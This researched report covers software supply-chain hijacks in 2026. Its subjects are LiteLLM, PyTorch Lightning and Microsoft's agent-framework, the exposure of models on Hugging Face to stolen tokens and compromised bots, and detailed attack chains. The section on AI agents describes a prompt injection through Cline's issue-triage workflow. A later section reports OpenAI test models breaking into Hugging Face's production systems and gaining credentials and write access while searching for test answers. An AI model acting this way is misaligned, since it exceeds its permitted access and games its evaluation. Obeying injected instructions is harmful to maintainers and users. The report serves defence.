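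A thief may not need a session, because programmers' tools keep keys and write tokens in ordinary files. The malicious `trivy-action` searched more than 50 locations for them on machines that companies ran themselves. Developers also install many small add-ons that can carry malware. On 18 May 2026, GitHub found that a poisoned extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, had compromised an employee's device. In its *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub assessed that the attacker had copied only internal repositories. The same extension on a library maintainer's laptop could have exposed publishing tokens.

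The LiteLLM attacker also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account. Boost Security found that someone used it to close the public warning about the malware and to change company repositories and his personal ones. Boost considers the changes to his personal repositories proof that the attacker had his personal access token, but a stolen browser session would have allowed the same changes. The 230 secrets in the scan job included GitHub tokens, and the attacker may have taken one of those along with the PyPI credentials.

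After the warning appeared, 123 GitHub accounts flooded it with short thank-you messages, apparently to bury the useful comments. Many belonged to real developers, and 42% were at least six years old. Boost thinks malware had stolen the developers' session tokens. At least 72% of the accounts had already posted spam in a discussion of the Trivy attack, so the attackers can't have gotten those accounts through the LiteLLM malware. Aqua Security lists Git credentials and SSH keys (which programmers use to log in to other machines) among the things the Trivy malware searched for, but not browser sessions. The attackers could have used stolen Git tokens or bought access from someone else.

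### Stolen tokens that publish more malware

Many people who install a library also publish one. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects their tokens, attackers use the tokens to hijack more packages, and those packages collect tokens from more people. The attackers can therefore keep spreading the malware without finding another flaw.

Attackers can continue this cycle by hand or automate it. Raj and Misal think the three days between the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks gave TeamPCP time to sort through stolen credentials and choose a target. They report that in the group's attack on npm on 20 March, a self-spreading program used stolen npm tokens to compromise packages under at least 28 publishers' names in less than a minute. They count more than 45 infected packages in all.

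The malware in PyTorch Lightning could also spread. PyTorch Lightning is a library that organises the code for training AI models, and its main package, `lightning`, has over 11 million downloads a month. On 30 April, an attacker uploaded version 2.6.2 to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes malware built to steal developers' credentials and publish infected versions of any package the stolen tokens gave access to.

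In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa (2026) examined the code and found that it handled npm publishing tokens and could write changes to GitHub repositories. A compromised Python library could therefore help an attacker infect JavaScript packages. Neither Costa nor Sonatype names a package that the code went on to infect.

Security researchers group the Lightning hijack with other attacks under the name "Mini Shai-Hulud", after Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025. Costa uses the name for the techniques the attacks share, because the evidence about who carried them out is weaker. Someone claimed responsibility under TeamPCP's name during the Lightning hijack, but nobody had verified the claim. The related attacks include one on a package from the software company SAP on 29 April, the day before Lightning. The timing is consistent with Lightning's token having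 been stolen through SAP's package, but Costa reports no evidence of this.

Costa also doubts that a fully automatic worm released the Lightning versions, though the malware could spread by itself once published. Between 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, the attacker removed debugging messages and hid the malware's output. She takes this as a sign that a person tested the first version and then corrected it.

### What Lightning AI has disclosed

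Costa found several signs that the attacker had not used Lightning's normal release pipeline. The malicious versions had no matching tag, release or workflow run on GitHub. The attacker had built them with different versions of Python and the packaging tools than the pipeline uses. The project's workflow normally publishes `lightning` and two related packages within seconds of each other, but only `lightning` received the malicious versions.

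The project's normal releases used a long-lived PyPI token instead of Trusted Publishing. The token may have covered only `lightning`, which would explain why the related packages were not compromised. Alternatively, the attacker could have had wider access and chosen the most useful target.

Costa thinks the build details fit an upload from a developer's machine better than one from the project's CI. The details don't show whose machine it was, and an attacker with a stolen token would normally build the files on their own machine. The token could have leaked from a build, a maintainer's account or a laptop.

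When a security researcher posted a warning on GitHub, an account called `pl-ghost`, apparently connected to the project, closed it within about a minute and replied with a mocking image. The attacker may have controlled that account as well. Malware could have found credentials for both PyPI and GitHub either on a maintainer's computer or in a build that held both.

Sonatype attributes the hijack to a compromised publisher account. Lightning AI has not confirmed this. In its advisory, last updated on 12 May and reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the company wrote that the root cause was "still under investigation". By then it had revoked and replaced all internal credentials connected with its release process. The copy OSV published on 29 June still gave no cause.

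## Can a release pipeline with signing and two-person approval still be hijacked?

Signing and two-person approval did not stop an attacker from publishing a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 through the company's official release process on 21 October 2026, seven months after the hijack in March. One engineer's account started the release and another's approved it, but the attacker controlled both. The company's pipeline then "built, signed and published" the package, as LiteLLM put it. The release installed a credential stealer and a backdoor, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026).

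Most of the evidence comes from the company. Two days after the attack, its director of security and one of its engineers published a full account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). It replaced the updates LiteLLM had posted during the investigation, some of which were wrong. For example, the company first believed that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch users' forum. Articles written in those two days may still repeat the earlier version.

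### What LiteLLM had changed since March

In March, the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's official pipeline. On 30 March, LiteLLM released its first clean version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments, stricter security checks and a separate release process. According to the Korean summary, the company also moved releases to a dedicated repository and adopted Trusted Publishing. By October, it was also signing its container images.

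The separate repository, which Jensen and Wang call the releaser, fetches LiteLLM's code, builds it and publishes the result. The company tightly restricted who could approve changes there. To publish a version, an authorised engineer normally started the release and then a special account approved it. That account was locked to a physical device in the company's office, so a thief who had copied an engineer's token could start a release but not finish one.

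LiteLLM also hired a security company, Veria Labs, to audit its proxy, the server that customers run to pass requests to language models. LiteLLM started paying outsiders who reported flaws, including flaws in its supply chain. The audit covered the product, whereas the October attacker came in through an experimental internal system.

These changes were a sensible response to the suspected theft of a stored token in March. But LiteLLM enforced its new rules through GitHub settings, which an owner of a GitHub organisation can change.

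### From a leaked key to an owner's account

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an open-source tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, replaced the commit, and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

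Replacing a commit removes a secret from the files that visitors normally see, but not from copies that people or automated scanners have already made. GitHub may also keep serving the old commit to anyone who has its hash, and Jensen and Wang link to the original commit in their own account. Only revoking the key would have made the copies useless.

The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The agent platform was an experiment in letting AI agents write code and open pull requests, and it needed a GitHub token to do this. LiteLLM had given the platform a token that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, rather than to a separate account for automated work, and the token was not limited to certain repositories. The attacker extracted it and gained an owner's access to every repository the company had.

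The token was for GitHub's command-line program, and GitHub issues such tokens after the user has logged in with a second factor. On the website, GitHub asks even a logged-in owner to confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes. According to Jensen and Wang, it skips this check for someone using a command-line token.

### Collecting two more identities

The attacker next targeted the secrets stored for LiteLLM's automated builds. GitHub does not display stored secrets, even to an owner, but it does make them available to workflows. Someone who can push a branch can often add and run a workflow that sends the secrets elsewhere. The attacker did this in several internal repositories.

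The results included the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Jensen and Wang's description implies that LiteLLM had made these personal tokens available to its build automation. If so, anyone who could read the build secrets could act as both engineers and satisfy a two-person approval rule alone.

Socket, a company that monitors software packages, found outside evidence for this stage. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reported that the workflows ran 11 days before the malicious release. That puts them on 10 October, when LiteLLM says the attacker first took the owner's token.

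The attacker had owner-level access for those 11 days and spent part of that time in other internal systems, mostly looking for keys to paid language-model services. Publishing a malicious LiteLLM release may not have been the original aim, since the keys are valuable in themselves. But a hijacked release would reach many more keys, because customers store theirs in LiteLLM's proxy.

### A blocked change and a stolen approval

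To publish malware through the official process, the attacker had to change what the releaser built. They prepared a change that would make the releaser fetch the package from a malicious repository, and tried to make the proposal and its approval look normal. Even with three stolen identities, they could not get the change approved because the restrictions on the releaser were too strict.

The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach, because changes to a repository's protection appear in the organisation's audit log. The release followed at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California), and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 UTC. If the log entries triggered an alert before then, nobody acted on it in time.

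Once the releaser pointed at the malicious repository, the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The normal rule also required the device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions. For the time being, any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it.

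Jensen and Wang point out that the stricter rule might not have helped, since the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attacker used separate identities because that left fewer suspicious log entries.

They are right that an owner could have removed the rule, but it is less clear that the rule would have made no difference. Removing it would have been one more visible change that somebody might have noticed. However, the attacker had just switched off the protection on the releaser without being stopped, so another log entry might have been missed too. The timing is some evidence that the rule mattered, because the attacker had held the owner's token since 10 October and published in the very week that LiteLLM relaxed the rule. The attacker may have been waiting for an easier route, or may simply have finished looking for other keys.

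The owner still had control over the whole arrangement, which the office device could not change. Two-person approval protects against one dishonest or compromised engineer, but much less against someone who can edit the list of approvers.

### Why the official pipeline signed the malware

A release pipeline builds whatever source its maintainers have pointed it to, without checking whether the code is safe. Trusted Publishing did not stop the upload either, because the request came from LiteLLM's real releaser, after a start that appeared to be properly approved. That stage did not check which repository the source had come from.

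Signing happened at the same point in the process, so the signature was genuine, like the attestations on the first two hijacked Ultralytics versions. The attacker did not need to steal a signing key or forge a signature in either case.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. From 15 November it used keyless signing instead of a stored key, according to its list of incident reports. In keyless signing, the workflow proves its identity and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing would not have prevented the October release, because the genuine workflow requested the signature.

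A similar attack had hit AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages, on npm in July 2026. According to Microsoft's *unpacking asyncapi npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026), a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow ran a stranger's code and exposed the access token of the project's bot account. The attacker used the token to push changes to branches that triggered automatic releases. The project's own release workflows, which used short-lived credentials of the kind behind Trusted Publishing, then published the malicious packages. AsyncAPI's attacker needed only the bot's token, while LiteLLM's needed an owner and two engineers. LiteLLM's extra approvals made the attack longer and more visible but did not stop it.

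After the attack, LiteLLM assumed every key, token and login in the organisation had leaked. It removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was confident the attacker had not touched, and began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside services. Ultralytics and Aqua Security had both been attacked again after replacing only some of their credentials.

### Early warnings from PyTorch and TensorFlow

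In the summer of 2023, researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan used access to a PyTorch build machine to gain the ability to release the library. They described how they did it in January 2024. The Ultralytics attacker later reused a script that Khan had published.

GitHub normally provides a new machine for each job and discards it afterwards. A project that needs special hardware or more speed can also connect its own computers, called *self-hosted runners*, as PyTorch did. If the project doesn't wipe such a machine between jobs, a program left behind by one job can monitor the next.

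Under GitHub's default settings at the time, maintainers had to approve workflows from people who had never contributed before. After one accepted contribution, however small, a person's later pull requests could run automatically. The two researchers used this rule as follows:

1. They corrected a minor error in PyTorch's documentation, and a maintainer accepted the correction.
2. They opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow, which ran their code on one of PyTorch's own machines.
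3. Their program stayed on the machine after the job had finished.
4. When later jobs with more access ran there, the program collected their tokens.

The tokens would have let them change PyTorch's releases on GitHub and upload files to the cloud storage the project used for distribution. They published nothing malicious and reported the problem in August 2023 to Meta, where PyTorch originated. The case closed in December. They recommended that any public project with its own build machines require approval for every outside contributor's workflow and use machines that are wiped after each job.

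Praetorian, the security company where both men worked, published a similar finding the same month about TensorFlow, Google's library for building models. An outside contributor could have run code on TensorFlow's self-hosted machines, uploaded malicious files to its GitHub releases, and obtained a bot account's token. By December 2023, the maintainers had begun requiring approval for workflows from all outside pull requests and had limited the automatic GitHub token to read-only access in jobs on those machines.

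The fixes correctly addressed that weakness by keeping strangers' code off the build machines. They would not have helped LiteLLM, where the attacker had the owner's token and could run workflows as an insider. But Stawinski and Khan got from a minor job to a release much as the LiteLLM attacker did, by collecting credentials that other jobs needed.

### AI agents with access to the pipeline

Some projects now use AI agents for some release-related work, such as sorting bug reports or writing fixes. These agents need credentials and may read text written by strangers. Both caused problems for Cline, an AI coding assistant with many users, in February 2026.

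Cline's maintainers had added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude sorted new issues, the reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone could open an issue, and the workflow inserted the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Khan showed that an attacker could therefore put instructions in the title, a technique called *prompt injection*. The attacker could tell the agent to install a package, and installing a package can run code on the build machine.

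The sorting job could not publish Cline, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release job, which could. An attacker could therefore steal the publishing tokens by poisoning the cache, as at Ultralytics. The entry method was new because an attacker persuaded a model to run a command instead of hiding the command in a branch name.

Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow soon afterwards but failed to revoke all its publishing tokens. On 17 February, someone used an npm token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours. Cline confirmed that an unauthorised person had used its token. According to Khan, someone else had found his test and used the technique against Cline before he published the flaw. The issue-sorting agent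 was therefore the likely way in, though the evidence for the token's theft is less direct than the evidence for its use.

The LiteLLM attacker used a leaked key to get into the agent platform and took the GitHub token stored there, without having to trick a model. An agent that opens pull requests needs permission to propose changes but not to administer the organisation. If LiteLLM had given the agent a separate account with access to only a few repositories, the leaked key would have exposed far less.

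Attackers also target developers' AI tools. On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to push a malicious commit to the repository of Microsoft's `durabletask` library, and GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. According to StepSecurity, the attacker had planted configuration files that ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in VS Code or in the AI coding tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor. An attacker could steal a developer's release credentials this way even if the developer only opened the project to look at it.

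### Microsoft's agent-framework: no established cause

On 17 November 2026, four weeks after the LiteLLM hijack, an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. The available evidence suggests that the attacker did not use the official pipeline.

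In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirmed for Microsoft on 25 November that someone had uploaded versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 without authorisation, and that the malicious code was in the packages and not in the repository. Taylor did not explain how the attacker had gained access. Microsoft had taken the GitHub repository offline as a precaution. It was still closed on 1 December, with no date for reopening, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

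In *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, written for Wiz, Benjamin Read (2026) noted that malicious version 1.26.1 had no matching tag or release on GitHub. For each version, Microsoft normally publishes a ready-to-install package, a source archive, and a new version of the framework's core library. The attacker published only the ready-to-install package and left the core library at 1.26.0. Read concluded that someone may have built 1.26.1 outside the normal process and uploaded it directly, but he considered the root cause unconfirmed.

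Signing did not help distinguish clean from compromised versions because the last clean version, 1.26.0, also had no attestation, according to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). A missing attestation is a warning sign only when a project normally supplies one.

The best clue so far also came from SafeDep, which found that PyPI listed two maintainers for the project, `microsoft` and `vibiret`, and that the `vibiret` account was created on the day of the attack. PyPI does not show the public which account uploaded a file, so only the date links `vibiret` to the malicious versions. Neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the upload log that could confirm the link.

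If the attacker did add `vibiret`, they probably had more than a stolen upload token, since only an Owner can add collaborators. They may have controlled an Owner's account or session, or persuaded an Owner to add `vibiret`. Alternatively, `vibiret` may have belonged to a real employee and the date may be a coincidence, though an unlikely one.

The timeline is consistent with an attacker who still had access. PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 at 21:06 UTC, and the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*. Quarantining the first version had not removed the attacker's ability to publish another. PyPI blocked the second version at 21:16.

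On 18 November, `vibiret` still had access to `agent-framework` and five related projects. This was a risk even to people who followed the standard advice to go back to 1.26.0, a clean version. `agent-framework` is a *metapackage*, which contains little code and mainly installs other packages. Version 1.26.0 requires an exact version of the core library, but it accepts any release below 2.0 of four of the projects that `vibiret` could publish to. A fresh installation pinned to 1.26.0 would therefore have included any new malicious release of those four. SafeDep found no such release, and Taylor later wrote that Microsoft's other packages for the framework were unaffected.

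*The Register*, a technology news site, suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that nobody else has confirmed this. The closed repository is consistent with it, but Microsoft could have closed the repository to investigate. Being an administrator on GitHub also doesn't automatically give someone rights on PyPI. The attacker would still have needed to find a PyPI credential or misuse a release workflow, and the file comparison suggests the attacker didn't use the workflow.

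This attack outwardly resembles an earlier Microsoft case, but SafeDep found nothing in common between their malware or servers, and Read had not linked them either. In the earlier case, in May 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions of `durabletask` straight to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching builds in Microsoft's repository.

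## How could an attacker replace a model under its official name?

An attacker can replace a model by getting write access to its repository on the hub, or by getting someone who has that access to accept a harmful change. Researchers have shown that both are feasible, and intruders got into parts of Hugging Face's own systems in 2024 and 2026, but nobody has reported altered weights in a published model from any of these cases. Investigators could analyze the malicious files in hijacked libraries, but for models they have had only exposed credentials and have had to infer what an attacker could have done with them.

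The phishing and malware that attackers use against library publishers should also work against people who publish models, because the hub relies on the same kinds of login session and stored token. Four other routes have evidence of their own:

| Route | What happened | How close it came to a replaced model |
|---|---|---|
| A write token left in public code or data | A researcher used one to create a repository in Meta's Llama organisation in 2023 | Write access demonstrated |
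| A token stored in a hosted app | Hugging Face suspected in 2024 that an intruder had read apps' secrets | Possible; no reported change to a model |
| A bot whose changes owners accept | Researchers ran their own code on the bot's machine in 2024 | Partly demonstrated; they did not take the bot's token |
| The hub's own systems | An intruder gained credentials and write permissions in July 2026 | Possible; Hugging Face found no changed model |

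### Tokens left in public code and data

Programmers sometimes paste a token into a script to get it working, then publish the script with the token still in it. Hugging Face's tokens all begin with the same characters, so anyone can search public code for them. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes such a search of GitHub and Hugging Face by the security company Lasso Security in November 2023.

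GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 matches, so Lanyado repeated the search with different letters after the fixed opening to get fewer results per search. Lanyado then submitted every token to the hub's `whoami` service, which reports whether a token works, who owns it, which organisations the owner belongs to and what the token allows.

Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. For many of these organisations, the tokens almost certainly only allowed reading private files. Replacing a model requires write permission, which 655 users' tokens had, and 77 of those could write to organisations' repositories. Lanyado reports full read and write access to the organisations behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three families of language models. Each organisation had models with millions of downloads.

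To demonstrate the access, Lanyado created a new model repository called `test` in Meta's Llama organisation. Lanyado does not report trying to overwrite Llama 2, but the token would very probably have allowed it, because Jiang and colleagues had found that write rights covered all of an organisation's models. The test also showed that an attacker could publish a new model under Meta's name, and users would have no earlier version to compare it with.

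Many of the affected organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens on the day Lasso reported them. Lanyado does not say whether anyone else had found and used the tokens first.

Some owners never respond to warnings about leaked tokens. By April 2025, the security company Tenable had found a hub token with privileged permissions in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source project for models that handle images as well as text. According to Tenable's *LLaVA-NeXT HuggingFace Token Disclosure* (2025), its staff contacted the maintainers five times between 14 April and 2 June. The problem was still there on 10 June, when Tenable published its warning and advised people to treat all models and other files from three organisations on the hub (llms-lab, LongVa and Evo-LMM) as untrusted.

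Tenable did not report any tampering, but its advice still makes sense. Anyone could have found the token, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the files were still the ones their owners had uploaded.

GitGuardian counted over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face tokens on public GitHub in 2025, about as many as in 2024. This figure isn't comparable with Lasso's 1,681 because Lasso counted only working tokens.

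A more recent count of working tokens comes from Truffle Security, which makes a program that searches files for secrets. Its staff scanned Hugging Face's public datasets and checked whether the secrets they found still worked. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, published after the July 2026 intrusion, reports 787 working Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation.

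Only 63 of the tokens came from owners who had leaked them in their own datasets. One was a write token that the head of product at an AI infrastructure start-up had left in the company's own benchmark dataset. About 700 had already leaked elsewhere, for example in a GitHub repository, before people collecting code and web pages to train AI models copied them. As with LiteLLM's leaked master key, deleting the original doesn't help, because the copies keep working until someone revokes the token.

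Hugging Face scans public uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working secret. But when a token has been copied, the email usually goes to someone who doesn't know the token's owner. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens only when they appear in the public repositories or storage of Enterprise organisations.

Truffle Security also looked for PyPI and npm tokens and found none that worked. Leaked hub tokens may stay valid longer than leaked registry tokens, or people may have leaked fewer registry tokens. The scan found 349 working GitHub tokens, 130 of which could be used to rewrite build workflows. These could put models at risk too, because some model makers publish to the hub from a GitHub workflow.

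### Tokens inside hosted apps

Hugging Face also runs apps for its users, which it calls *Spaces*. Many are web pages where visitors can try a model. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024), developers can store secrets for an app, such as hub tokens or keys to other services, and the app receives them as environment variables. Some apps need write permission, such as those that train a model and save it to the user's account.

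On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and said it suspected that the intruder could have read some Spaces secrets, according to BTW Media. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the secrets included Hugging Face tokens. The company revoked them and emailed the affected users before the announcement.

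If any of the tokens had write permission, the intruder could have used it to change its owner's models until Hugging Face revoked it. There is no public report that this happened. Hugging Face also removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace an action to a person, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

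Attackers can also obtain secrets through mistakes in individual apps. Security Boulevard describes two flaws in Gradio, a popular toolkit for building such apps, that let attackers read files and steal an app's secrets. Researchers reported the flaws to Hugging Face in December 2023.

Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, looked for such problems in 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. Their software flagged 936 apps that might have leaked secrets through publicly readable logs, even though the developers had stored those secrets in the officially recommended way. The researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks. They also found 139,475 apps running outdated toolkits with known flaws that could let an attacker run code and read any secret in the app's environment variables.

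The figures show how many apps may be exposed. An attacker could change far fewer models through those apps, because some of the secrets are not hub tokens and some hub tokens lack write access.

### A conversion bot that owners trusted

Hugging Face offered a service that converted models from pickle to the safer safetensors format. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service loaded its pickle file, saved the model's weights in the new format and opened a pull request from the official account `SFconvertbot`. The repository's owner then decided whether to accept the new file. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, so owners had little reason to be suspicious of a pull request from the bot that they hadn't asked for.

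The weakness was in the loading step, because a pickle file can run code as soon as a program loads it. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how HiddenLayer researchers put their own code into a model file in 2024 and submitted it for conversion. The code ran on the live service, which then opened a pull request with the converted model. The researchers also got the machine to contact a server outside Hugging Face, which showed that an attacker could send data out.

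The bot's token was in the machine's environment variables, where the researchers' code could have read it, but they stopped without taking it. They built their own app resembling the service to test whether an attacker could stay in control after one conversion. Their altered code was still running when they reloaded the page.

An attacker with the bot's token could have opened pull requests in the bot's name on any repository on the hub. With lasting control of the service, they could have altered every model people sent for conversion. They could also have stolen the tokens of users who converted private models.

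The service compared file sizes and rejected a conversion if the new file's size differed from the original's by more than 1%. HiddenLayer's code ran before this check and disabled it. The check would not have caught altered weights anyway, because changing the numbers in a file doesn't change its size.

The attacker would still have needed owners to accept the pull requests, but many owners probably would have accepted them. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. On one Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in a month, the bot's pull request was the only one the owners had ever accepted. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had compromised that model.

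A conversion should change a model file's format but not its weights, so an owner could have checked the result with a short program that loads both files and compares them. This works only if the owner trusts the original file and loads it on their own machine. HiddenLayer advised owners who had accepted conversions to look for changes to their weights.

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, to give it time to shut down or protect the service. HiddenLayer does not say what Hugging Face did in response. Gu and colleagues described the flaw in the past tense in 2026, which may mean it had been fixed by then.

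### An intrusion into the hub itself

An attacker with enough control over the hub's own systems would not need a publisher's token. In July 2026, a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got into Hugging Face's production systems while searching for the answers to the test.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that the models were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days of that period.

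The models reached an internal database, production machines, a few source-code repositories and credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the models still got into one stored secret that contained 136 keys. They also obtained write permissions, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places in the company's software supply chain, the code and workflows behind its own packages and container images. Neither Dubach nor noze reports that the models could also write to customers' model repositories.

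Write access to Hugging Face's software could still have put models at risk indirectly. Many programs download models with the company's Python library, and a hijacked release of that library could load weights other than the ones on the hub.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Eleven days later it published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to that account's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder accessed five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and the intrusion affected no other public datasets and no models, Spaces or packages.

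The evidence is stronger for the packages and images than for the models. Hugging Face builds its own packages and images, so it knows which hashes they should have, and according to noze the hashes matched. As long as the intruder couldn't alter the list of expected hashes, a match shows that the files are unchanged. Customers' models are harder to check because only their owners know which updates are genuine. Hugging Face can search its logs and the repositories' histories for suspicious changes, but it may miss some.

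A search of this kind is reliable only if the logs cover every way of changing a model and the intruder could not have edited them. Even then, a change made with a customer's stolen token would look like the customer's own work. Users who downloaded a model before July can check for changes without relying on the logs by requesting the same commit again and comparing the files.

Hugging Face found that no unauthorised package had shipped, but Dubach warns against reading too much into this, because the models had still obtained write access. The models were looking for the test answers, and changing a checkpoint would not have helped them find those. The untouched checkpoints are therefore little evidence of whether the hub could have stopped an attacker who set out to replace one.

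The findings come from Hugging Face, which worked with outside forensic specialists. No independent investigator had publicly confirmed the longer account when noze wrote about it. The account is detailed, though, and Hugging Face later openly corrected parts of it, including its description of the five datasets.

A clean result in July also could not rule out later misuse of credentials copied during the attack. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their own tokens and check their accounts for recent activity.

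### What a malicious commit looks like

Suppose an attacker copies a write token from an employee of a company that publishes a chat model, then uses it to upload altered weights to the `main` branch.

The company would see one new entry in the repository's history, which would appear to come from a real colleague. The attacker could make the message describing the change sound routine. The weights file would have a new hash, but its size would not change if the attacker had kept the same number of parameters in the same format.

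Opening the file wouldn't help much, because it contains millions or billions of numbers. HiddenLayer points out that people need a program to compare two versions of a model. The program would show that the numbers had changed, but they also change whenever a company retrains a model for good reasons. Changes to the configuration, the chat template or custom code are easier to review because these are text files, and the owner can read which lines are different.

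Unlike outsiders, the company can check internally whether anyone meant to release new weights. In a small team with one model, asking colleagues might be enough. This is harder in a large organisation where many people and automated jobs upload files. When HiddenLayer did its research, Google and Microsoft together had 905 models on the hub.

If the attacker submitted the change through a trusted bot instead, the owner would see it before it took effect. But the bot's pull request would give an innocent reason for the new weights file, such as converting the weights to a safer format. Once the owner accepted it, the history would show the owner's approval.

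Users would see even less, because the model would keep its name, web page and publisher. Programs that hadn't pinned a commit would download the new files like any other update. A careful user could find the commit in the history, but it would be under the name of someone who works for the company and would probably have no signature to check.

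## What have hijacked library releases achieved?

The attackers behind the 2026 hijacks mostly stole credentials. These can keep working after the victim removes the malware, whereas the cryptocurrency miner in the 2024 Ultralytics hijack used electricity and processor time only until someone deleted it. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has confirmed a breach through a hijacked LiteLLM release. Many other organisations may have lost secrets the same way, but there is little public evidence of what the attackers did with those secrets.

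### On import, or whenever Python starts

Code in a Python library can run as soon as a program loads the library with an `import` statement. According to Sonatype, the attacker behind the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning changed a file that runs on import. The changed file silently started a background process, which fetched Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte script that the attacker had made hard to read.

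The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7, the first of the two malicious versions in March, was in the proxy server code and also needed an import to run. Willison explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) that version 1.82.8 didn't need an import because the attacker had added a `.pth` file.

Python looks for such files every time it starts. They normally list extra folders for Python to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`. The malware therefore ran whenever someone started a Python program from the same installation, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Many programmers keep a separate installation for each project, which limits how often the file runs but not what the malware can read.

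The March malware in version 1.82.8 ran the next time Python started, and in 1.82.7 it ran on import. PyPI's statement that it "ran on install" is therefore imprecise, but the difference matters little for 1.82.8 on a build machine, which may start Python again seconds after installing the package.

The startup trigger also caused trouble for the attacker, because any Python process the malware starts also runs the `.pth` file and can start another. Trend Micro describes an endless loop of new processes that crashed victims' machines.

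People could also have got the malware without choosing to use LiteLLM. The Hacker News (2026) points out that an AI agent toolkit could have installed LiteLLM as an unpinned dependency, so teams had to check what was on their machines, not just which tools they knowingly used.

The attackers behind the October and November hijacks used startup triggers as well:

| Release, 2026 | When the malware ran | What it looked for | What else it could do |
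|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, March | On import | Cloud, SSH, Kubernetes and database credentials, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets | Stay on Linux machines and spread into Kubernetes clusters |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8, March | Whenever Python started | Same as 1.82.7 | Same as 1.82.7 |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, April | On import | Cloud and GitHub credentials, environment variables | Fetch more code and publish infected packages |
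| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October | Whenever Python started | Cloud, SSH and build secrets, browser passwords, AI tool tokens, model providers' keys | Fetch and run new code every hour |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November | Whenever Python started | Secrets from Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions | Nothing further reported |

### What the malware took

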